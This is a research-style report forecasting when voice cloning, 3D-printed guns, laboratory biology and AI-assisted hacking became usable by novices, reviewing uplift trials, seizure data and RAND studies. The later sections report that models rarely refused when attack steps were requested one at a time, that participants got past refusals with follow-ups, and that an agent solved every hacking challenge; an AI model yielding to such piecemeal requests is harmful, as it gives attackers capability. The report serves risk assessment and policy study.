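If the crossing is the point when a novice could make a convincing copy of anyone's voice from a short recording, January 2023 is a reasonable date. The lead times are then as follows:

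| Indicator | Signal | Date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Lyrebird opens to the public | September 2017 | 64 months |
| Seconds of audio | Five seconds is enough | June 2018 | 55 months |
| Public code and tutorials | Jemine's toolbox and set-up guide | June 2019 | 43 months |
| Similarity to the real voice | VALL-E nearly matches real speech on LibriSpeech | January 2023 | Less than a month |
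| Price of copying anyone's voice without technical skill | ElevenLabs is free | January 2023 | None |

Public code had the shortest lead time of the three early signals, but a forecaster in 2019 could not have known that the wait would be three and a half years rather than one. Similarity scores and price came much closer to the right date but left almost no time to prepare. Tracking similarity scores every year from 2018 might have given more notice, because they measured the quality that was still missing. But YourTTS was still more than a point short of real speech on LibriSpeech in 2022, and its score gave no indication that the gap would nearly close within a year.

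## 3D-printed guns

The first files for 3D-printing a gun went online in 2013, and thousands of people had them within days, but police rarely came across printed guns until 2021. That delay of about eight years was longer than for fake nudes or cloned voices. One reason is that a website can make an image for its user, but anyone who downloads a gun file still has to make the gun.

### The Liberator and the alarm of 2013

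On 5 May 2013, Defense Distributed, an American group that designs guns, published the files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded them over 100,000 times in two days, according to *Printing Terror*, a study of right-wing extremists' use of printed guns. Within a week, two journalists from The Mail on Sunday had bought a £1,700 printer, made the parts and carried them onto a Eurostar train. A former British security minister said "this is going to be a real problem", and some newspapers and politicians warned of possible hijackings.

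Walther (2014) was calmer, arguing in *Printing Insecurity* that existing arms controls already covered printed guns but governments should keep watching the technology. *Printing Violence*, by the gun-control group Everytown, later called the Liberator more a theoretical threat than a practical one because it fired a single shot and was not durable. By mid-2024, the hijackings and political assassinations that people had feared in 2013 had not happened.

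### What changed around 2020

The most thorough count of cases comes from Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms*. They collected 186 cases from news reports, police announcements and experts, dating from 2014 to August 2023. The yearly total stayed in single figures until 2020 and rose sharply from 2021. The researchers sorted the guns into three kinds, which official statistics often mix:

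| Kind of gun | Cases |
|---|---|
| Fully printed, apart from minor items | 14 |
| Hybrid: printed parts combined with unregulated, non-printed ones | 64 |
| Printed frame fitted with commercial gun parts | 87 |

Some cases involved more than one kind, and others involved only accessories or unidentified objects. One semi-automatic design, released in 2020, appeared in 46 of the 64 hybrid cases. Its designer meant it for people in countries that regulate gun parts, and published detailed instructions with it. BBC's *3D printed guns* reported that by 2022 Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) considered printed guns "credible and viable".

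Printers had also become much cheaper. The most common printers in the 186 cases belonged to a series that started at around €200 in 2023, and *Firearms Industry Amber Alert*, an NCA warning to gun dealers, mentions printers for as little as £100. The journalists of 2013 may not have bought the cheapest model, so comparing these prices with the £1,700 they paid probably exaggerates the fall. AsiaOne's *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) cites an industry estimate that the number of printers worldwide grew from 30,000 in 2012 to over three million. *Blocking the Blueprint* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2024) attributes the technology's rapid progress to expired patents and a large online community of hobbyists.

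American publishers were selling guides to making guns at home in the 1960s, long before 3D printing. The online groups that formed after 2013 added people who tested designs, corrected the files and answered questions. When YouTube and Reddit restricted these groups, they moved to other sites. Most members are hobbyists acting legally in the United States, and many of the best-known designers have condemned extremists' use of their work.

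### How many printed guns police recovered

American figures come mainly from Everytown, which collects them from city police forces. Michigan Public's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) reports Everytown's totals for 20 cities. New Zealand's 2024 figure is from New Zealand Police's *Police target illegal 3D printing operation* (2025), and its other figures are from RNZ's *Firearms seizures in 2025* (2026). London's Metropolitan Police and Police Scotland (2025) released their figures in response to information requests. A dash marks a year without a comparable figure.

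| Year | 20 US cities | New Zealand | London | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | – | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023 | – | – | 4 | 2 |
| 2024 | 325 | 42 | 4 | 0 |
| 2025 | – | 87 | – | 0 (part of the year) |

Printed guns remained a small share of seized firearms even where their numbers grew quickly. They made up 0.6% of the firearms New Zealand police seized in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025. The New Zealand figure for 2022 may be too low, since an officer quoted in an undated NZ Herald article estimated "fewer than 20" a year. An arms-trafficking researcher told The Brussels Times (*3D printed weapons*) that printed guns were a "very, very small fraction" of seizures in Belgium. Germany's police union warned in December 2026 that officers were finding more printed guns nationwide, according to *Polizeigewerkschaft warnt vor 3D-gedruckten Waffen* (2026).

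Larger figures usually include guns that were not printed. "Ghost guns" are homemade guns without serial numbers, and many come from kits of factory-made parts. *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026) reported that New York City's police seized 10 ghost guns in 2020 and 293 in 2025. In 2026 they had seized 199 by 10 August, down from 304 by the same date in 2024. But the police said that printed guns were still increasing, so the ghost-gun total was moving in the opposite direction from printing. The national count of homemade guns recovered in crimes, which rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023, and Ontario's count of privately made guns submitted by police for tracing, which rose from five in 2020 to 213 in 2023, also include homemade guns that were not printed.

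A single police operation can make arrest figures jump. France went from no recorded arrests to 14 in 2024 after police broke up one network, according to *3D Printed Gun Arrests in 2024 Steady Yet Lower than 2023*. Some of the rise that Schaufelbühl and colleagues found is due to greater attention, because police forces published more reports about printed guns from 2021.

Counts of recovered guns also don't measure harm. Someone fired a printed gun, or a gun with printed parts, in only eight of the 186 cases, including accidents. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission's *Tackling firearms through intelligence* says that no deaths in Australia have been attributed to privately made guns. A minister told Parliament in January 2026 that Britain does not record offences with printed guns separately (Parallel Parliament's *Firearms* (2026)). The best-known killing linked to a printed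 gun is the 2024 shooting of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in New York. Police say the gun was probably printed, and Everytown describes it as a homemade weapon with a printed frame.

### What court cases show about the makers

Several people with no known training in gunmaking tried to print a gun and failed. Daniel Harris, a British extremist, never made anything resembling a gun. *CTRL, HATE, PRINT* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2021) describes a printed weapon that police found at the home of Dean Morrice, a former army driver, and that did not work. In New Zealand, Karl Hutton pleaded guilty to attempted manufacture because police found parts but no complete gun.

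According to the National Crime Agency (2026), its officers arrested David Boylett in July 2021 when he was about 15 minutes from finishing a gun. He had no stated training, but he had collected many documents about guns and owned metalworking equipment. He was 62 and unemployed when a court jailed him in August 2026. In April 2025, police in Auckland raided a group that had produced dozens of parts and two assembled guns. Police also found dozens of failed prints, so cheap printers and downloaded files had not removed the need for practice. Practice matters in laboratory biology too.

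These cases suggest that determined amateurs could succeed from about 2021, but the cases cannot show how often amateurs did. Police are more likely to catch some makers than others, and court reports seldom describe a defendant's skills. RSIS's *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* says most people who print guns are enthusiasts, who may already know a good deal about guns. Schaufelbühl and colleagues called for research on who the makers are.

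Someone who buys a printed gun needs none of these skills. By 2020, people in Spain and Germany were trying to sell printed guns. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found four European offers, priced from €900 to €2,500. Some of the people caught with printed guns may therefore never have used a printer.

### Why the rise took eight years

The delay has four main explanations: early designs were poor, printing took skill, other guns were easier to get, and few people wanted a printed gun.

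Poor early designs best explain why 3D-printed guns didn't spread sooner. Cases increased in North America, Europe and Oceania from 2021, despite large differences in gun laws, so the cause was probably something that changed in all three regions. Better designs had just appeared, and makers mostly chose them. Cheaper printers alone can't explain the increase. Researchers had made working Liberators on entry-level printers, but fully printed guns remained rare after prices fell.

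The pandemic also affected all three regions. 3Dnatives (2022) reported that a British official suggested the pandemic had made homemade guns more attractive by disrupting smuggling. This disruption may have contributed in 2021, but it cannot explain why New Zealand's count doubled between 2024 and 2025.

The skill needed for printing is harder to assess. The failed prints in Auckland show that skill still mattered in 2025. Comparing countries doesn't help much, because similar printers and files are available in all of them.

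Comparing countries gives better evidence of how access to ordinary guns affects printing, but that evidence is mixed. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found about 0.10 cases per 100,000 people in Canada, 0.06 in Australia, 0.04 in New Zealand and 0.02 in the United States, where ordinary guns are easiest to buy. These four rates suggest that strict gun laws encourage printing, but Britain, which has some of the strictest laws in the world, had only ten cases, or about 0.015 per 100,000.

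British criminals had another source of guns, blank-firing pistols converted to fire live ammunition. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Stopping imports of firearms through collaboration* cites a 2024 assessment that most future gun violence would probably involve them. When converted pistols became harder to get, criminals made more use of counterfeit guns, according to the National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime*. The same report found no significant change in criminals' overall ability to get guns in 2025. Whether people use printed guns seems to depend on how easily they can get other guns, legally or illegally, rather than on how strict the law is. Rebels in Myanmar, who had few alternatives, used printed guns in the civil war.

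*Printing Terror* appears to contradict this, because nine of its 35 extremist cases were in Britain, more than in any other country. But three of the nine involved only files for printing guns, and British prosecutors often use terrorism law against extremists who possess such files. The availability of conventional guns also explains less about extremists' behavior, since in six of the 23 cases where someone tried to make or get a printed gun, the person already had conventional ones.

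In the United States, kits were the main substitute for printed guns. Everytown reports that recoveries of guns built from Polymer80 kits fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024, after lawsuits and new regulations. It argues that criminals are turning to printed guns as kits become harder to buy. This shift may have added to the increase in printed-gun cases, but cases in North America had already more than doubled in 2021, before the federal rules of 2022.

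Low demand is the least convincing explanation on its own, because criminals wanted guns throughout the period but lacked a reason to prefer printed ones. Better designs therefore explain most of the timing, and the availability of substitutes explains much of the difference between countries. The explanation for the difference between countries is less certain, because the country figures are small and partly reflect how much police forces publish.

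### Laws aimed at the printer

About a third of American states restrict homemade guns, and New South Wales in Australia has made it an offence to possess the design files. In May 2026 New York enacted a law that could require new printers to detect and block gun designs. An expert panel must first set standards, so the requirement won't begin before 2029, and it could be postponed if the panel finds it unworkable. California's legislature is considering a similar bill.

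The head of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both measures, told reporters that "it's not going to work" because criminals will find ways around it. The software could also block harmless objects that resemble gun parts, and millions of printers already in use lack it. One large manufacturer, Creality, has voluntarily banned gun files from its online storage, according to Everytown (2025).

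### Dates and readings for printed guns

Printed guns have no packaged tool or hosted service in the sense used for software, because someone still has to assemble the gun.

| Product | First demonstration | Published file | Packaged tool | Hosted service | Wave of novice harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully printed guns | 2013 | May 2013 | None | None | None documented |
| Hybrid guns | By 2020 | By 2020 | None | None; illegal sellers by 2020 | Unknown; police cases rose from 2021 |
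| Printed frames on commercial parts | – | – | None | None | Unknown; police cases rose from 2021 |

The lead times below end in 2021, when police cases rose. That year is only a rough estimate of when the capability passed to novices, because nobody knows how many of the makers were novices.

| Indicator | Signal | Date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published file | Liberator | May 2013 | About 8 years |
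| Interest | 100,000 downloads in two days | May 2013 | About 8 years |
| Printer price | From £1,700 to about €200 | Between 2013 and 2023 | No clear date |
| Reliable design with a full guide | Leading hybrid design | 2020 | About 1 year |

Downloads were a particularly poor measure of demand, because people could download a file in a moment without committing to make anything. The published file was a weak signal until people had a reliable design, a cheap printer and working instructions. A forecaster who waited for all three would have avoided the false alarm of 2013 but had only about a year's warning before cases rose.

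## Laboratory biology, before and after language models

In 2002, American researchers built an infectious virus from its published genetic sequence. Synthetic DNA has become far cheaper since then, and language models now answer many laboratory questions better than specialists do, but there is no public evidence that novices can repeat this work. Practice matters, as it does with printed guns, and biologists have long disagreed about how far a published protocol can replace it.

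### Know-how that written instructions leave out

The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and even they had trouble repeating one another's work. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) describes how the programme moved production of one agent to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The new plant had the written instructions, but it still needed years of further work and experienced staff from older plants before production succeeded.

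Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, had money but few experienced people to learn from. Its assets may have reached $1 billion, and the head of its biological work had studied virology in graduate school. Between 1990 and 1995 its members tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, with no known victims. By contrast, the sect's chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

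Writers on biological weapons often cite both cases as evidence that tacit knowledge matters. The Soviet case is stronger evidence, because the new plant had instructions, equipment and trained scientists, and mainly lacked people who had done that job before. Aum may have failed for other reasons. At least one of its cultures was a harmless strain, and its members worked in a hurry and in secret.

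Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term covers very different things. It can mean muscle memory, judgement that experts could write down but seldom do, or knowledge spread across a team. The writers work with SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, and they rank laboratory skills by how long each takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
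|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to other equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no guide covers | Years |

These times are judgements based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and nobody has measured them. Jia and colleagues at SecureBio argue that the simplest route to harm needs only the skills near the top of the table. If so, the Soviet experience has limited relevance, because starting production at a new plant requires the skills near the bottom.

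### Cheaper DNA and a list of bottlenecks

Reading DNA became cheap before making it did. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. The price of synthesis, or making DNA to order, fell less. Companies charged several dollars per base (one letter of the genetic code) in the early 2000s and less than ten cents by the late 2010s, so the price of a 1,000-base gene fell from several thousand dollars to under $100.

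The price of synthesis is the more relevant of the two, because DNA companies now do a step that biologists used to do by hand. These companies can refuse customers, and many check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had reconstructed a much larger virus than the one from 2002, using mail-order DNA, for about $100,000. The team members were specialists, so their success showed that the materials had become affordable, but not that the work had become easy.

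The same year, the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*. The committee behind it wanted a consistent way to compare new biological capabilities, and judged each one on four factors:

- how usable the technology is, including how quickly it is developing
- how usable the result would be as a weapon
- what expertise, resources and size of organisation an attacker would need
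- how well governments could prevent, recognise and respond to an attack.

The committee then named the bottlenecks for each capability and developments that could remove them. People who wanted to redesign an organism, for example, could not reliably predict how a genetic change would affect it, so the committee recommended watching for progress in prediction. It put recreating known viruses in its highest category of concern, partly because it thought fairly common laboratory skills and basic equipment would be enough to rebuild many of them.

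A list of bottlenecks is more useful to a forecaster than a price curve, because the date depends on the slowest step. But the committee set no thresholds, gave no dates and relied on its members' judgement. It also did not say how long a novice would need to acquire "fairly common" skills, and nobody tested that on a large scale until 2025.

### Why no wave of novice attackers followed

Cheap DNA, published protocols and online videos were available by the late 2010s, but no wave of attacks by novices followed. The two best-known biological attacks in the United States involved trained people. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated food in restaurants and made 751 people ill. A nurse led the work, and the commune had its own medical laboratory. In 2001, mailed letters containing a dangerous bacterium killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was an army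 researcher, who died before any trial.

Many specialists think there have been no novice attacks because the work is difficult. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, adds that developing a weapon takes several stages, which people have to fit together within a lasting organisation. On this view, a cheaper tool for one stage makes little difference.

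Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that relying on tacit knowledge for protection creates a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. His case is good evidence that a determined amateur can learn manual skills, but it is weaker evidence about biology, because chemists don't have to keep cells alive and one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

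Lack of skill can't fully explain why biological attacks are rare. According to Jia and colleagues at SecureBio, American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter a single international competition in genetic engineering. Many people therefore have basic laboratory skills, but almost none of them have attacked anyone, most likely because very few want to. Guns and explosives are more predictable, and a contagious disease could infect the attacker's own side.

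Screening by DNA companies may have stopped some people too, but there is no public count of would-be attackers whom it turned away.

Even if motive is the main limit on biological attacks, the number of people with the skill matters. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out an attack if able to. A million trained people would include one such person, and a hundred million would include 100. The risk could therefore rise seriously if novices gain the ability, despite the long absence of attacks. Historical cases can't settle whether novices have gained it.

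### The Active Site trial

In early 2025 OpenAI's language model o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The leading model scored 43.8% in this comparison and the virologists 22.1%, according to the review article *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). At that score, a beginner who trusted the model would still have received more wrong answers than right ones.

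That summer Hong and colleagues tested whether such models help beginners in practice. Their participants, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They offered everyone 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in all, with hourly pay and a bonus for completing the trial.

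Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items, and could try each task as often as they liked. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

The researchers had planned for 40.4% of the language-model group and 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but only 5.2% and 6.6% did. Outside forecasters had also expected far higher rates. With nine successes in total, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

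After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the models may have given no benefit. For a task that 20% of novices complete with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 28% would complete it with models, though anything from 15% to 52% would fit the data.

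For the core tasks combined, the estimate was 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate by that upper limit gives 15.5%, so about five in six novices would still have failed.

The clearest benefit came in growing cells. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. Across all participants, those with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, presents this as a sign that models can help a little even with tasks that involve tacit knowledge.

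More than half of the internet group grew cells with no teacher and no chatbot. Biologists usually learn to do this from a mentor, and the researchers had expected beginners to find it difficult. The result is some evidence against the view that hand skill is the main obstacle.

The models were less useful when participants had to plan how to join pieces of DNA, and often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

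Participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work, although a model can't see what has gone wrong without one. Heavier users were no more successful at growing cells than lighter users. Between weeks two and eight, people with models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups probably preferred YouTube because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like.

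*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more than novices, since they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Such people are closer to the user described in AI companies' safety thresholds. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit, but could check this only for growing cells and among people who all had little experience.

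The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks, whereas a determined person might practise for a year, and they could not ask anyone for help or study the techniques at home.

### Computer problems and a pilot at Los Alamos

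Zhang and colleagues gave their 57 participants problems that need only a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were an estimated 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), so the benefit in this study is clear. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes a question, so this comparison favours the novices.

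The large multiple reported in the study is relative to a low baseline. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of the study, puts average accuracy at 5% without models and 17% with them. That is a ratio of 3.4, lower than the study's multiple, so the two must have used different averaging methods. Either way, novices with models still got most answers wrong.

The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. Some participants must have overruled good answers or asked poor questions, as people in the laboratory trial seem to have done. If so, novices could gain more from the same models by learning to use them better. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, as 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses.

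*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller study of practical work. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to complete a routine three-day experiment with harmless bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

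With groups this small, chance could easily produce the difference. If ChatGPT had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would still turn up about 26% of the time. Scientists also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what novices can do unaided.

The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. An early version of the experiment used a model that accepted video and speech, and it repeatedly generated instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Volunteers found the video and audio distracting and went back to text. The model in the final version didn't make this error, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

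### Bad plans and failed experiments

Hong and colleagues recorded that, of the 60 people with models who requested materials for the DNA task, 56 had asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed during the lab work itself. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

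Many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore counted what each person used in their last attempt:

| Stage of the DNA task | People with models remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 | 27 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 4 |
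| Succeeded in the laboratory | 12 | 17 |

Of the 65 people who did not complete this task, 48 never reached the bench with a workable plan. Among the 29 who did, 41% succeeded, about twice the 21% that the original count of 56 implied. The real rate for an average novice is probably lower than 41%, because people who could find a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory.

We can roughly estimate how much the bad plans lowered the completion rate. If all 77 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 32 would have completed the DNA task. Of the 12 who did complete it, four also finished the other core tasks. At the same rate, 10 or 11 of the 32 would have finished all the core tasks, or about 14% of the group. That is about twice the internet group's 6.6%, but still a small minority.

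These counts cover only people who had access to models. The internet group made the same choices without a chatbot and asked for the right materials about as often. Bad advice is therefore a good explanation of why the models gave no advantage, but it explains less fully why beginners failed, since beginners without AI advice failed too.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes that models made in 2025. The older models handled vague or incomplete questions badly, which novices are likely to ask, and the newer models handle them better. The researchers expect that a new trial would find a larger benefit. That is plausible, but they tested the models' advice, not what people did with it. No published laboratory trial appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models.

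### How much hand skill still matters

Better advice can help only people who would otherwise fail for lack of it. In the DNA task, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed anyway, and most of the 12 who succeeded did not finish the other core tasks. Those who regard hands-on skill as the remaining barrier can cite these failures, as well as the experience of professional scientists. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* cites a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT as finding that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

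Newer models also still have trouble with expert judgement. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, up to the point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria for a good choice. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge they needed.

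An expert could supply a hint like that, but a novice usually wouldn't know which hint to give. This supports the view that people with some training will benefit from AI before complete beginners do. The test was hard, however. The agents had one try at each task and were graded against what the laboratory had decided at the time, and drug discovery requires more original judgement than repeating a published experiment.

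AI may be better suited to routine work, though the usual tests may not measure this well. Ordinary laboratory work includes blurred images and conflicting results, and beginners produce many of both. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduced 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data, on the grounds that tests built from published charts can miss these problems.

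The two sides disagree more about how long hand skills take to learn than about whether they matter. The trial supports Jia and colleagues at SecureBio on the simplest skills, since most beginners could grow cells within eight weeks, but it supports the sceptics on the complete sequence, which 144 of 153 people failed to finish. A longer trial with 2026 models would help settle this, especially if it recorded which failures came from bad plans and which from clumsy work.

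### Automated laboratories

A novice who could hand the physical work to machines would not need hands-on laboratory skill. Commercial "cloud laboratories" have run experiments for remote customers since the 2010s, but most customers are scientists who know exactly what to ask for. AI agents could let novices use these laboratories without that knowledge.

*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory that scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University presented in *Nature*. A user types a request in ordinary language, and AI agents plan the experiment and operate the instruments. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and read it back.

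The system still depended on skilled people to build the laboratory, prepare and restock its supplies, deal with some equipment failures and interpret some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA, with no cells or animals, so they did not cover two of the three core tasks in the Active Site trial. The Shanghai team did not test whether novices could use the system.

AutoDNA checks its instructions in a simulation before running them. This catches mistakes such as measuring before the sample is in place, but does not check whether an experiment is dangerous. One of the system's developers has said that such a laboratory would need its own security plan, with points where a person must approve the work. Turner recommends screening experiments in advance and recording who authorised them. The operator of a shared laboratory could do this, much as a DNA company can check an order,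 but someone who owned the machines could skip it.

AI companies have begun to test how far their models could run a laboratory alone. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an outside evaluation for OpenAI in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check the results, all in simulation. A simulation is good for testing planning but less informative about how a model would handle breakdowns and supply shortages, the problems AutoDNA needed people to solve.

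### Dates and readings for laboratory biology

The dates below are for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a published method in place of public code.

| First demonstration | Published method | Packaged tool | Hosted service | Wave of novice harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2002 | Has not occurred | Has not occurred for the whole task; DNA synthesis and cloud laboratories cover parts of it | Has not occurred |

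With no known crossing, the indicators don't yet have lead times. It is only possible to count how long each has been signalling:

| Indicator | Signal | Date | Time to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | First virus built from its sequence | 2002 | 24 years |
| Price | DNA under ten cents a base | Late 2010s | Under 10 years |
| Written tests | o3 outscores 94% of virologists | Early 2025 | Under 2 years |
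| Novices' work on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with models | 2025 | Under 2 years |

Predictions that cheaper DNA would lead to a wave of novice attackers have been wrong so far. It's too early to call language models' test scores a false alarm, because the best evidence that novices can't yet do the laboratory work comes from models released by August 2025. Novices could have gained that ability since then without anyone noticing.

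## Hacking with AI agents, 2025 to 2026

An AI agent can carry out a computer attack for its user, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to do the experiment by hand. RAND's tests with Claude Code suggest that novices could probably carry out simple attacks this way by April 2026, but there is no good evidence that they can break into well-defended networks. Criminals and state groups attacked many organisations with free AI tools in the autumn of 2026, but investigators have rarely established how skilled the attackers were.

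### The trial with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the first of RAND's two studies to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial from September 2025 to January 2026. Participants attempted capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a practice system and finding a hidden piece of text as proof. The challenges included three attack chains, each covering a break-in from start to finish.

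The researchers randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical training. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI, and those with technical training were 1.4 times faster.

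Most of the estimates for whole chains were statistically insignificant, and so were the differences in speed. Each group had only about 78 people, spread over several skill levels. If half of a group were novices, an 18-point difference would amount to about seven people. The speed comparison covers only those who finished, so if AI helped some weak participants to finish slowly, their times would make the AI group look slower than it should.

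Aguirre and colleagues think AI helped novices with the opening questions by teaching them some of the basics and motivating them to continue, which is different from making every later task easier.

Safeguards may have held the AI group back. Half of its members had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those, about 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups. A determined novice might have had less trouble. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (a "script kiddie" is an unskilled hacker who runs other people's code) tested ten models and found that they rarely refused when users asked for one step at a time, though the same models could identify the danger in a separate test. When 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight simple attacks, those with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. This is a real gain, but it may not be enough to complete an attack.

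### The same challenges with an agent

In RAND's second study, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two models on sale to the public in April 2026. The agent solved every challenge, and the researchers had little to do except step in when a process got stuck. RAND's summary mentions no outside sponsor.

They concluded that novices would be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Unskilled attackers used to need code from better programmers, even for well-known flaws, but the agent can write that code on request.

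The main weakness of this conclusion is that no novices took part. A researcher can tell when a process is stuck, whereas a beginner might wait for hours or give up. But a beginner could also ask the agent, or another chatbot, what had gone wrong. RAND would need to repeat its first trial with agents to settle this, and the design already exists.

One model also used progress that another model had made earlier on the same target. RAND reports this as a danger because an attacker could finish a break-in that someone else had started. The earlier progress also means that at least one success may have been easier than it looked.

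AI also helps defenders, but tests on undefended machines don't measure that help. Sperisen and colleagues think these tests are almost too easy to measure anything, and recommend tests in which people try to detect and stop the agent.

### What the user no longer has to do

With a chatbot, a novice had to understand each answer, type the commands, interpret the result and decide what to ask next. A person who succeeds at each such exchange 80% of the time will complete ten in a row only about 11% of the time. An agent runs the commands itself, reads the results and tries again after a failure, so success no longer depends on the user's ability to follow instructions.

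RAND changed both the model and how it was used, so comparing its two studies can't show how much each change mattered. Other tests suggest that the software around a model matters a good deal. In *Cyber Model Arena*, a set of tests by the cloud-security company Wiz, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 42% with one agent program and 59.3% with Claude Code. Anthropic has described experiments in which models from the time of Claude Sonnet 3.5 attacked simulated networks on their own through a toolkit called Incalmo. The researchers told the models only about the toolkit, the scenario and the goal. Those networks had no active defences either.

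This matters for forecasting because the models in RAND's first trial may already have been capable of more than the participants could get out of them. A trial of people using chatbots measures only what they can do with chatbots, so its result can be out of date as soon as someone releases a new program for the same model.

Contest entrants noticed the change early. A member of Anthropic's staff entered Claude in PicoCTF, a hacking contest for school and college students. He began by pasting in the first challenge word for word, and the only problem was that he had to download another program. According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), Claude solved most of the challenges and finished in the top 3%.

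Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) quotes an experienced competitor who felt he had no chance in a San Francisco contest without an agent. He used a $100-a-month subscription and a one-line prompt asking the agent to solve the challenge and keep track of its progress. The prompt took no skill to write, but he needed skill to set up a separate machine beforehand with a large collection of specialist tools. A novice would not have known which tools to install, though agents can increasingly work that out.

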